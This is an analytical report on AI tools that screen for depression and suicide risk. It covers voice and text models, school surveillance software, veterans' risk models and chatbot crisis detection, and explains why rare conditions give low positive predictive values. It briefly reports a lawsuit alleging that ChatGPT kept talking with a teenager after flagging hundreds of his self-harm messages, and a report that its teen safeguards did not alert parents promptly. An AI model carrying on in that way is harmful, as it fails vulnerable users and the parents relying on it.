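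In the slides, the company defended a tool that would give no definite answer for 35% of people. It argued that results for the other 65% would be a 15-fold improvement, because doctors screen for depression at fewer than 4% of American primary care visits. But the increase would be in the number of people screened, and the randomised trials give little reason to assume that screening alone makes people better.

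The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and shut down before it could file its application. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, chief executive Chang blamed bad timing and a distressed market, and said the company would release its core work for others to use. Developers who adopt the model can choose a different threshold. Similar products are still on sale. In June 2026, Canary Speech (2026) announced that its voice analysis was available for appointments on Zoom.

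### A text tool that misses few cases

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work there, trained a language model to estimate users' PHQ-9 scores from their first week of conversation. The training data contained 3,111 real questionnaire scores and 2,413 estimates by AI models. On 422 other users, the tool had an AUC of 0.88, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%.

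The PPV was as high as 91% partly because about 80% of those 422 users scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. Flagging every user would have given a PPV of about 80%.

The table estimates how both tools would perform in other groups. The 23% figure comes from *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026), which analysed recordings of 1,108 ordinary primary care visits, 253 of them with patients who were depressed according to the PHQ-9. PPV here is the share of flagged people who would score 10 or more.

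| | Kintsugi's voice tool | Ash text tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.3% | 92% |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 64% |
| PPV in the original study | 69% | 91% |
| PPV at 23% prevalence | 44% | 43% |
| PPV at 8.6% prevalence | 20% | 19% |
| PPV at 5% prevalence | 12% | 12% |
| People flagged per 1,000 at 8.6% | 303 | 408 |

The text tool's PPV at 8.6% is 79 ÷ (79 + 329), or 19%. This is almost equal to the other tool's PPV, even though the text tool misses far fewer people. Per 1,000 people, it would find 18 more with high questionnaire scores and produce 87 more false positives, about five for each extra person found. Many services would accept this if the follow-up were cheap.

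Tieleman and colleagues defend the low specificity by arguing that a missed case is generally worse than a false alarm. They also explain that it was not entirely deliberate. The model's training data included few people without symptoms, which pulled its estimates towards the group's average score of about 16. Of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms (a score of 0 to 4), the model put only one in the correct range and gave ten a score of 10 or more. Most people in the general population have minimal symptoms, so the tool's specificity there could be even lower than 64%.

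The 64% is itself uncertain, because only 83 test users scored below 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 74%.

Some of the apparent false positives may be people whom the questionnaire missed. Tieleman and colleagues had another AI model compare 750 users' conversations with their questionnaire answers. It found that 10% of conversations contradicted the overall score, and 33% did among users with minimal scores. For example, someone might report no trouble sleeping and then describe lying awake all night. No clinician interviewed these users, and some language models overrate distress, so the 33% could be too high.

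Because people come to Ash for help, a PPV near 90% may be realistic among its users. The lower figures apply to screening the general population with the same method. Tieleman and colleagues list population-level screening as a possible use but say it would first need testing on other platforms and populations.

### Why artificial samples overstate performance

Researchers have good practical reasons for using balanced samples. If 5% of people are depressed, a team has to assess about 2,000 people to find 100 cases. Recruiting 100 patients from a clinic and 100 healthy volunteers is much quicker.

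Such a sample raises the PPV, as the earlier examples showed. A case-control design can also inflate sensitivity and specificity, because it often compares clearly ill people with clearly well people. Suppose a tool flags 10% of healthy volunteers, which gives it a specificity of 90%. In a medical practice, 200 of every 950 people without depression might have anxiety, grief or chronic pain. If the tool flags 40% of those 200 and 10% of the other 750, it produces 155 false positives instead of 95, and its specificity falls to 84%.

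Two studies in Fisher and colleagues' review illustrate the difference. One compared 124 depressed Russian speakers with 77 healthy controls and reported an accuracy of 99%. Another, in Korea, compared depressed patients with people who had other psychiatric illnesses and reported a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of 25%. The Korean comparison group contained only 17 people, so the specificity estimate is very imprecise, but telling depression from other psychiatric illnesses is much closer to what a clinic needs to do.

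The same design can hide missed cases. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* warns that speech tools may be better at identifying severe depression than mild depression, and that most studies did not give enough information about severity to check this. A tool that looked sensitive among hospital patients could therefore miss many milder cases in general practice. Whether this does harm depends on how many of those people would have recovered anyway.

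Some summary scores can be uninformative even when a study uses a natural sample. Fisher and colleagues' review includes a study of emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their healthcare teams. Only 127 of the patients had a recorded depression diagnosis, so labelling every patient as not depressed would have been 97% accurate. The model was 92.5% accurate, well above the review's average, but it found only 13% of the depressed patients and had an AUC of 0.54. The review's table also gives its precision (PPV) as 92.5%, which is incompatible with its F1 score of 0.091. That F1 score and the 13% sensitivity imply a PPV of about 7%.

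By contrast, another model in the review found 97% of the cases among 302 volunteers, almost half of them depressed, but also flagged 83% of the people who were not depressed. Its F1 score was 0.67, much higher than the previous model's.

### Comparing people with their own past

Defenders of digital phenotyping can reply that it should not be used to screen strangers. D'Alfonso and colleagues focus largely on clinicians who already know the patient. Such a clinician might notice a change in the patient's usual sleep or phone use and ask about it at the next session. Software could also detect behaviour that tends to come before a relapse and remind the patient to use skills learned in therapy.

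A personal baseline would remove some of the false alarms in the time-at-home example. The unemployed man and the carer are at home every day, so a tool that looks for change would not keep flagging them. The teacher's holiday is a change, so it might still trigger an alert. But someone who was already depressed when the tool began recording would appear normal.

Relapse is also more common among former patients than new depression is among the general public. If 30% of a group will relapse within a year, a tool that tried once to identify them with the voice tool's sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 54%, compared with 20% in the general population. But a monitoring tool checks repeatedly, and 30% a year is only about 3% a month. If the tool had to detect each month's new relapses with the same accuracy, its PPV would be about 8%. For half its alerts to be right, it would need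 a specificity of about 98%. Monitoring a higher-risk group is therefore justified only if the tool is much more specific or its false alarms do little harm.

False alarms would probably do less harm when these tools monitor diagnosed patients for relapse. These patients perhaps already have a clinician, so a mistaken alert may lead to only a phone call. It could cause worry or prolong treatment, but it would seldom add a new diagnosis, so the risk of diagnostic inflation is much smaller. Spotting a relapse early could also be very valuable.

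Fisher and colleagues point out that identifying who is depressed is different from tracking changes within one person. The tools' ability to track such changes is mostly untested. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) says that most voice studies assess people only once and that long-term data are scarce.

The Ash tool shows how hard it may be to track change. Its PHQ-9 estimates are wrong by about 4 points on average, and clinicians generally regard a 5-point change as meaningful. If the errors in two estimates were independent and followed a bell curve, about a quarter of users whose depression had not changed would appear at least 5 points worse. The real share is probably lower, because a person's writing style would cause similar errors in both estimates, and these would partly cancel out. Tieleman and colleagues accept that the tool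 needs testing against changes in individual users before anyone relies on it for alerts.

People stop filling in questionnaires, a problem that passive monitoring could address. Tieleman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100,000 participants in remote digital health studies, where the median person took part for only 5.5 days. In other research they cite, people whose depression was not improving stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than those who were getting better. A clinic that depended on questionnaires could lose track of the patients who most needed help.

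D'Alfonso and colleagues also consider a wider use, in which software periodically analyses the data of people who are not in care and advises some of them to seek it. They say developers should maximise sensitivity if missed cases are worse than false alarms. The cost formula supports a lower threshold in that case, but not maximum sensitivity, which would mean flagging everyone. When the software screens people who have never been patients, the prevalence is again that of the general population.

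## Records from deployed systems: thresholds, flags and what followed

Schools, health systems and chatbot companies already use software to screen for signs of mental distress. Most of it screens for risk of suicide or self-harm rather than for a disorder, and a person can have suicidal thoughts without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis. These systems still show how people respond to flags.

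### School software that scans pupils' writing

Gaggle Safety Management, an American company, sells software that scans what pupils write or search for on school laptops and accounts. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, explain that the algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence and sends screenshots to reviewers at the company, who alert the school if the problem might be serious. About 1,500 school districts with some 6 million pupils use it. Other companies may not have people review the flags. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 firms and found that ten reported automated flagging by AI, but only six reported a human review team.

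The companies keep their false alarm rates private, so the best figures come from districts with their own records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two thirds of these alerts non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. One student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

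If about one in three alerts was justified, Gaggle's PPV in Lawrence was higher than the roughly 20% expected of the voice and text tools in the general population. The comparison is loose because Gaggle's alerts also covered nudity and threats, and no clinician examined the pupils. Gaggle was at least an improvement on the district's older keyword filter, which made 546,572 detections after Gaggle's launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. A district official said most of those detections were false because the filter could not take account of context.

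In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At one arts school the figure was about one in four, and one of those students had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. A rate of 10% is not obviously too high, because figures cited in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) suggest that about 20% of American high school students have seriously considered suicide. The paper also reports that 35% to 43% of young people never tell their parents about such thoughts or about harming themselves. However, we can't tell from the share of students flagged whether Gaggle picked out the right ones.

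What happens after an alert varies widely. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases, and that families often had no idea anything was wrong. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a danger to themselves or others. Some of those evaluations may have saved lives or ended in a diagnosis, but Lurye gives no figures for either.

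School staff tend to regard a false alarm as harmless or even useful. One Vancouver counsellor said it gave her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise have met. That is a fair point about a friendly chat, but false alarms can also lower sensitivity over time, because the pupils who most want privacy stop writing where the software can monitor them. A girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, and the counsellor who praised Gaggle for catching self-harm said that students find workarounds once they know about the flags.

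Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software has a measurable effect on suicides. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 review of the evidence, told them that more alerts will not help a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor.

Parents can also buy MMGuardian, a subscription app that scans messages, searches and social media on their children's phones. Burke and colleagues say the company deliberately makes its suicide alerts "highly sensitive". Of 290 parents who completed most of the researchers' survey after an alert, 73 (25%) had no concern about suicide or self-harm once they had read the alert. The true share is probably higher, because parents had to report at least some concern to join the study.

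But 69 of the other 217 (32%) first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. About 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child. Parents' concern is not a reference standard for whether an alert was correct, and satisfied parents may have been more willing to respond. Still, many parents would accept one false alarm in four, or even several for each real one, to learn that their child might be at risk.

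### Suicide-risk models for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), by contrast, set a high threshold. Its suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET, calculates every patient's risk from health records each month and flags only the highest-scoring 0.1% at each facility. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) tested the model on five months of data from 2018. The table gives monthly averages.

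| | Suicides | Suicide attempts and deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of events missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Flagged patients were about 19 times as likely as the others to die by suicide that month, but the model still missed nearly all the deaths. Even if all 179 people who died had been in the flagged group, the PPV would have been less than 3%, because the model flagged 35 times as many people as died.

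The 0.1% limit keeps the work manageable, but it sets the number of flags regardless of how many patients need help. McCarthy notes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that patients at more moderate risk account for a substantial proportion of suicides. The older method also missed many suicides, because 72% occurred among patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9.

The VA has since replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, in use since June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the original left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. The new model includes them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it uses 650 predictors, up from 61, and identifies more cases. The 2018 figures therefore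 describe a retired model, though the same arithmetic applies to the new one.

### What happened to the veterans it flagged

When the system flags a patient, a coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and tries to contact them. Staff took time to adopt this routine. Clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% by September 2021.

Patients enter the top 0.1% when they are doing badly, often after a hospital stay, and many would improve anyway, like the participants in the DISCOVER trial. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore made three comparisons. During the programme, flagged patients completed 3.94 more outpatient appointments in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. Patients just below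 the threshold completed 1.53 more, a gap of 2.41. When the researchers ran the model on records from before the programme existed, the gap was already 2.02. The programme therefore accounts for only the remaining 0.39 of an appointment, or 0.31 after adjusting for age and sex.

Analysed by the same method, the programme slightly reduced psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. It also lowered the probability of a recorded suicide attempt by 5 percentage points and raised the probability of a new safety plan, which sets out what a patient will do in a crisis, by 8 points. These benefits are less certain than they look, because the groups' trends in most of these outcomes already differed slightly before the flag.

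REACH VET has not measurably reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. At 24 months they estimated that the suicide rate was 8% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, so they could have missed a worthwhile effect.

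### An alert that most doctors could ignore

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested a suicide-risk alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics do not routinely ask patients about suicide. The model flagged anyone whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. By the cost formula, that threshold is right if missing an attempt is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. That ratio seems reasonable when the assessment is a few questions. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 appointments, or 8%.

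The researchers then randomised how clinicians saw the flag. When a warning popped up on the screen, clinicians decided to assess the patient in 121 of 289 appointments (42%), compared with 12 of 307 (4%) when the warning was a note in the patient's summary panel. The notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of the 121. Clinicians who dismiss this many flags are unlikely to diagnose patients simply because they were flagged.

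No patient had a recorded suicide attempt in the following 30 days. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so about 19 attempts were expected among the 561 patients. That gap is too large for chance, although some attempts may not have reached the hospital's records. The assessments could not have prevented all the expected attempts, because about half were in the group whose clinicians rarely assessed anyone. The model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. If so, the real risk at its 2% threshold was much lower than 2%, and it flagged more people than the researchers intended.

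Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design, and positive predictive value was between 6% and 17%. They also calculated what a positive result would mean in different groups if a model flagged people who went on to harm themselves ten times as often as it flagged others.

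| Group and outcome over one year | Prevalence | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would instead give every patient treated in hospital for self-harm a full assessment and follow-up care. That seems right for a group in which 16% will harm themselves again within a year, since a model would mainly provide a reason to give some of them less care. Their approach is harder to apply to the VA, which cannot offer intensive outreach to 6 million people and has to choose who receives it.

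### A referral chatbot in England's talking therapies

Limbic Access is a chatbot made by the British company Limbic for people who have already decided to seek help. NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat depression and anxiety in England, put it on their websites. It asks people about their symptoms, gives them standard questionnaires and sends a summary, including the likely problem, to the clinician who will assess them. It also alerts the service to signs of risk.

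*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) covers 129,400 patients at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at the services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that did not. The increase was 29% among people from ethnic minorities and 179% among non-binary people. These groups have often been less likely to reach treatment, so at least part of the rise probably came from people services had been missing.

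Limbic advertises an accuracy of 93% at identifying eight common conditions. That figure does not separate missed cases from false alarms. It is also weak evidence of how the chatbot would perform among healthy people, because almost everyone who refers themselves to a mental health service has some problem. The clinician sees the chatbot's suggestion before the assessment, which saves time but makes the clinician's conclusion a less independent check.

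An earlier study by Rollwage and colleagues (2023), *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services*, covered 64,862 patients. Those who used the chatbot had shorter waits, dropped out less often and recovered more often. Limbic employees led both studies, and neither assigned patients at random. People who complete a chatbot referral may be more motivated or less ill, which would by itself raise the recovery rate. Rollwage and colleagues think the results are explained by better preparation for the first appointment, which could help people get the right therapy.

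### Crisis detection in general chatbots

Far more people confide in general-purpose chatbots. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend. After she died, it was clear that the only warning had been in her ChatGPT conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated the rate of possible psychosis or mania at 0.07%. The company said that because such conversations are rare, a detector has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of them, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease.

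OpenAI did not publish a PPV for its detector, but even an accurate detector can have a low PPV when few users are at risk. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users at risk and correctly ignores 99% of the rest. Among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would flag 1,350 correctly and 9,985 wrongly, a PPV of 12%. That many false alarms would be acceptable if flagged users were only shown a helpline number, but not if the police were called.

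OpenAI takes a similar approach to teenagers. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it accepted that it would sometimes warn parents when there was no real danger, and said this was better than staying silent. Despite this stated preference for sensitivity, researchers who tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers a year later found that it failed to report unsafe conversations to parents promptly, as Klein (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*.

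### Pressure from courts and legislatures

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued anyway. OpenAI disputes the family's claims. If the allegation is right, the failure was in the response to the flags, so a lower threshold would not have helped. A company that fears being sued for missing a suicidal user may still lower its threshold, because more flags are easy to produce and look like diligence.

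*Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student’s Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a new suit over the answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave a 13-year-old about her mental health. Schools also fear liability. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Bryan and Lurye that if a pupil writes something dark on a school device, such as a threat, "the school's going to be held liable".

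Lawsuits also give schools a reason to want fewer false alarms. Students in Lawrence sued their district for unconstitutional surveillance. In Tennessee, a family sued after Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke and police arrested and strip-searched her. A court also ordered a psychological evaluation, although she had shown no sign of illness in Lurye's account. Such cases have not ended the monitoring. Lawrence dropped Gaggle while the students' suit was under way but switched to a similar product, according to Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. Durham, North Carolina, did stop using Gaggle in 2023, after hearing that an alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family.

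California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and meet users' social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

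The law sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and the yearly count will not distinguish correct referrals from mistaken ones. Operators have reason to set a low threshold, because they may have broken the law if they fail to refer a suicidal user but not if they show a helpline number to a novelist writing a sad scene. A low threshold seems reasonable when the required response is only a referral shown to the user, provided nobody later treats the same flag as evidence of a disorder.

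An Illinois law brings routine screening closer to diagnosis. From the 2027–28 school year, public schools must offer pupils in grades 3 to 12 a mental health screening at least once a year, using tools the state provides free. Parents can opt out. The law does not require AI or set a threshold, so its effect will depend on the tool and on who follows up the results. A child screened every year would be screened ten times, so false alarms would add up, as they do with monthly phone checks.

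### Products that limit false alarms

Developers can favour specificity over sensitivity when false alarms would make users trust them less. Apple's hypertension notifications, released in September 2025, use a watch's optical heart sensor to check for signs of high blood pressure over 30 days. In Apple's validation study, the feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. If 150 of 1,000 users had undiagnosed hypertension, it would notify 62 of them and miss 88. It would also notify 65 of the other 850 users, giving a PPV of 49%.

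Apple could defend missing more than half of hypertension cases because the watch reaches millions of people who would otherwise not have been checked. But users who get no notification may assume they don't have hypertension. False alarms are easy to correct, since the notification includes instructions to measure blood pressure with a cuff for a week. Depression has no equivalent of the cuff, so developers of psychiatric apps have reason to be at least as careful about specificity.

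Canvas Dx, a device for diagnosing autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years, avoids doubtful answers by giving none. It combines a parent's questionnaire, a clinician's questionnaire and an analyst's rating of home videos. Megerian and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder*, compared it with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children who already had signs of developmental delay. It gave a result for only 135 of them:

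| | Autistic | Not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 63 | 15 |
| Negative result | 1 | 56 |

Among the children who got a result, the device had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a PPV of 81%. But about 29% of all the children were autistic, so nearly 60 autistic children were among the 290 who got no result. Overall, the device identified only about half of the autistic children. This does little harm if the rest keep their place in the queue for a specialist, and the device shortens that queue by settling some cases early. There would be more harm if a health service treated "no result" as a sign that a child was not autistic.

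A simpler safeguard is to ask the person. Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, screens everything pupils type. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that after a possible sign of danger, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, they get a standard set of questions about suicide, a helpline number and help with a safety plan, and the software alerts the school. If the pupil says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. The detector can therefore be sensitive without alerting the school to every false alarm, such as a song lyric. However, a pupil in danger who says no out of fear may wait up to 24 hours before anyone reads the chat.

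### Whether flags become diagnoses

None of these records track people from an AI flag to a new psychiatric diagnosis and then show whether the diagnosis was right. The VA's records come closest because they cover all of a patient's care, but McCarthy and colleagues counted appointments, admissions, safety plans, suicide attempts and deaths, not new diagnoses or prescriptions. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly, so there is no sign of a surge in treatment. REACH VET is also poorly suited to detecting diagnostic inflation, because its model uses existing psychiatric diagnoses and past suicide attempts to calculate risk, and many of the patients it flags already have a diagnosis.

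The Vanderbilt trial is more informative because its patients had come about headaches, movement disorders or memory problems. Walsh and colleagues searched the records for suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after each appointment. They found none in either group, so the 133 decisions to assess a patient did not lead to newly recorded suicidality in that period. The researchers did not report on new depression diagnoses or antidepressant prescriptions, and a month may be too short for either to appear.

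Even less is known about what happened to pupils flagged in schools. Researchers writing in Time pointed out that no study had followed up flagged pupils to find out whether they were at risk or received care. Burke and colleagues asked parents whether they had tried to find their child a new therapist or doctor, but a parent's search for help does not show that the child was diagnosed. In the Limbic studies, researchers measured referrals, waiting times and recovery, but did not interview patients independently to see who met the criteria for a disorder.

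The VA could fill part of this gap with data it already holds. It could count new diagnoses and prescriptions, as it did appointments, among patients just above and just below the 0.1% threshold, before and after the programme began.

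## Surveys, records and experiments on wider diagnosis and its effects

Recorded diagnoses of autism and ADHD were rising long before AI screening tools went on sale. Critics blame broader criteria in diagnostic manuals, clinicians who diagnose more readily, and a public that increasingly describes unhappiness in medical terms. Others reply that services are now finding people they used to miss. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, mostly in studies that did not involve AI.

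### Changes in the diagnostic manuals

Allen Frances, the best-known critic of diagnostic inflation, chaired the task force behind DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual (Webb, 2026, *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*). In *Holding the line against diagnostic inflation in psychiatry*, Batstra and Frances (2012) urged the profession to resist the trend. In *Saving Normal* (2013), Frances argues that false epidemics of ADHD, autism and childhood bipolar disorder followed DSM-IV even though its editors had tried to be cautious. He contends that drug marketing and hurried appointments turned small changes in wording into large changes in practice.

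A small change in a diagnostic threshold could add many patients. If inattention follows a bell curve and the manual sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of people exceed it. Lowering the threshold to 1.75 standard deviations would raise that share to 4.0%, an increase of roughly three quarters, and all the new patients would be people who fell just short of the old threshold.

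Frances's favourite example of a bad revision concerns grief. Under DSM-IV, clinicians generally did not diagnose major depression in the first two months after the death of a loved one unless there were more serious signs, such as suicidal thoughts or severe impairment. DSM-5 removed this exclusion in 2013 and asked clinicians to use their judgement instead. Supporters argued that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or a lost job, which the manual had never excluded, and that some bereaved people were going without treatment they needed. Opponents replied that an ordinary widow may have two weeks of low mood, poor sleep, little appetite, tiredness and poor concentration, which is enough to meet the five-symptom threshold for major depression. If a screening app had flagged such a widow soon after the death, the result would probably have been a false positive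 in 2012 but could have counted as correct after the 2013 revision.

Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, tested whether the DSM's criteria have loosened in general. They collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people using two consecutive editions of the manual, so any difference in the number diagnosed had to come from the criteria or how the researchers applied them. For each comparison, they divided the later edition's rate of diagnosis by the earlier one's (The Conversation, *Is psychiatry shrinking what's considered normal*). If 20 of 100 patients met the old criteria and 25 met the new ones, the ratio would be 1.25.

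*Kaleidoscope* (2020), a column in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, reports that the 476 ratios averaged 1.0, so the criteria did not loosen overall between DSM-III in 1980 and DSM-5 in 2013. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Frances's argument, though the criteria for some disorders could still have loosened or tightened. ADHD is a plausible exception, because DSM-5 raised the age by which symptoms must have appeared from 7 to 12 and lowered the number of symptoms an adult needs from six to five.

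*Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, an earlier analysis, reached a different conclusion. It classified each change to the criteria for 81 disorders by whether it would, in theory, let in more people or fewer, and found that the criteria had mostly expanded. The two results can both be right, because a change that could admit more people may admit hardly anyone in practice. For example, if a manual adds a tenth possible symptom to a list of nine, most people who have the new symptom may already have had enough of the others to be diagnosed. Counting patients is the better way to measure how many people get a diagnosis.

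Fabiano and Haslam's method cannot measure the expansion of a manual through new disorders, because a new disorder has no earlier rate to divide by. *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (Haslam, 2016) called this horizontal expansion, and the inclusion of milder cases vertical expansion. The later data did not support vertical expansion, at least in the written criteria. The method also provides little information about clinicians who apply the same criteria more loosely than others, as some in Norway seem to do with ADHD.

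### The youngest children in the class

School entry dates can be used to test whether ADHD diagnoses go to the right children. Most schools admit pupils by a cut-off date, so the youngest child in a class can be almost a year younger than the oldest. In *Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Month of School Enrollment*, Layton, Barnett and colleagues (2018) used American insurance records to compare children born in August with those born in September. In states with a cut-off of 1 September, the August children are the youngest in their class and the September children are the oldest in the class below. Doctors in those states had diagnosed ADHD in about 85 of every 10,000 August children and 64 of every 10,000 September children, a rate about a third higher for the August group. In states without that cut-off, the two groups did not clearly differ.

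A true difference in illness is a poor explanation, because babies born a few weeks apart should have much the same genes and pregnancies, on average. The effect also follows the school cut-off date. If something about late summer harmed the developing brain, the effect should appear in every state and should not appear in winter births. It does appear in winter births in British Columbia, where the cut-off falls at the end of December. *Influence of relative age on diagnosis and treatment of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in children* (Morrow, Garland and colleagues, 2012) found that boys born there in December were 30% more likely to have a diagnosis than boys born in January, and girls were 70% more likely. The most likely reason is that teachers compare children with their classmates, and a child who is eleven months younger fidgets more.

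The extra 21 diagnoses per 10,000 among the August children, a quarter of that group's total, were not necessarily all mistakes. The comparison cannot show whether doctors overdiagnosed the August children or missed cases among the September children, and probably both errors occur. Some September children may have ADHD that nobody notices because they are more mature than their classmates. Gosling, Caparos and colleagues (2023) pooled follow-up studies of children with ADHD and found that those who were young for their year were about as likely as the others to still have it later. If most of the extra diagnoses had been simple immaturity, more of them should have disappeared with age.

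A model trained on teachers' ratings or recorded diagnoses would learn the same bias. Comparing each child with others of the same age in months, instead of the same school year, would remove much of this bias.

### When the public meaning of a disorder widens

Most people decide whether they might be ill before they see a doctor, so the public's idea of a disorder affects who gets assessed. *Public awareness of mental illness* distinguishes between knowing about mental illness and having a broad concept of it, which is a readiness to apply the term to mild or unusual problems. Scores on the two barely correlate. The paper compares knowledge to accuracy and breadth to bias, which roughly correspond to a screening tool's AUC and its threshold. For example, two people may be equally good at judging which of their friends is the most depressed, while one thinks that a single friend is ill and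 the other thinks that six are.

People with broad concepts of mental disorder are more likely to diagnose themselves, without a professional diagnosis, than equally distressed people with narrower concepts. Young adults are especially likely to hold broad concepts and to diagnose themselves. This supports Haslam's theory of "concept creep", in which ideas about harm gradually expand to cover milder cases. It does not prove that the broad concept came first, since people who decide they have ADHD may then broaden their concept of it.

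In *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025) gave each of 6,142 Australians one of five descriptions of a person, chosen at random, and asked what, if anything, was wrong. The descriptions ranged from someone who was well but had a family history of depression to someone with major depression and suicidal thoughts, and one was of a person with some symptoms but too few for a diagnosis. Anyone who calls the well person depressed is using the word more broadly than the DSM does, but the survey would have to be repeated some years later to show whether people's use of the word has broadened.

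In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that campaigns to raise awareness of mental illness may be contributing to the rise in reported problems, an idea they call the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Part of this increase would be welcome, because it would come from people who were already ill recognising and reporting their illness. The rest would come from people who interpret ordinary distress as a disorder and behave accordingly. For example, a student who gets nervous before presentations might decide that she has an anxiety disorder and start to avoid them. Avoidance tends to make anxiety worse, so she may develop the disorder over time.

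*Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* describes how this could become a spiral. High prevalence figures prompt more campaigns, the campaigns encourage more people to see their troubles as illness, and prevalence is then higher in the next survey. A screening app might strengthen this spiral more than a poster would, because its message is about the reader personally.

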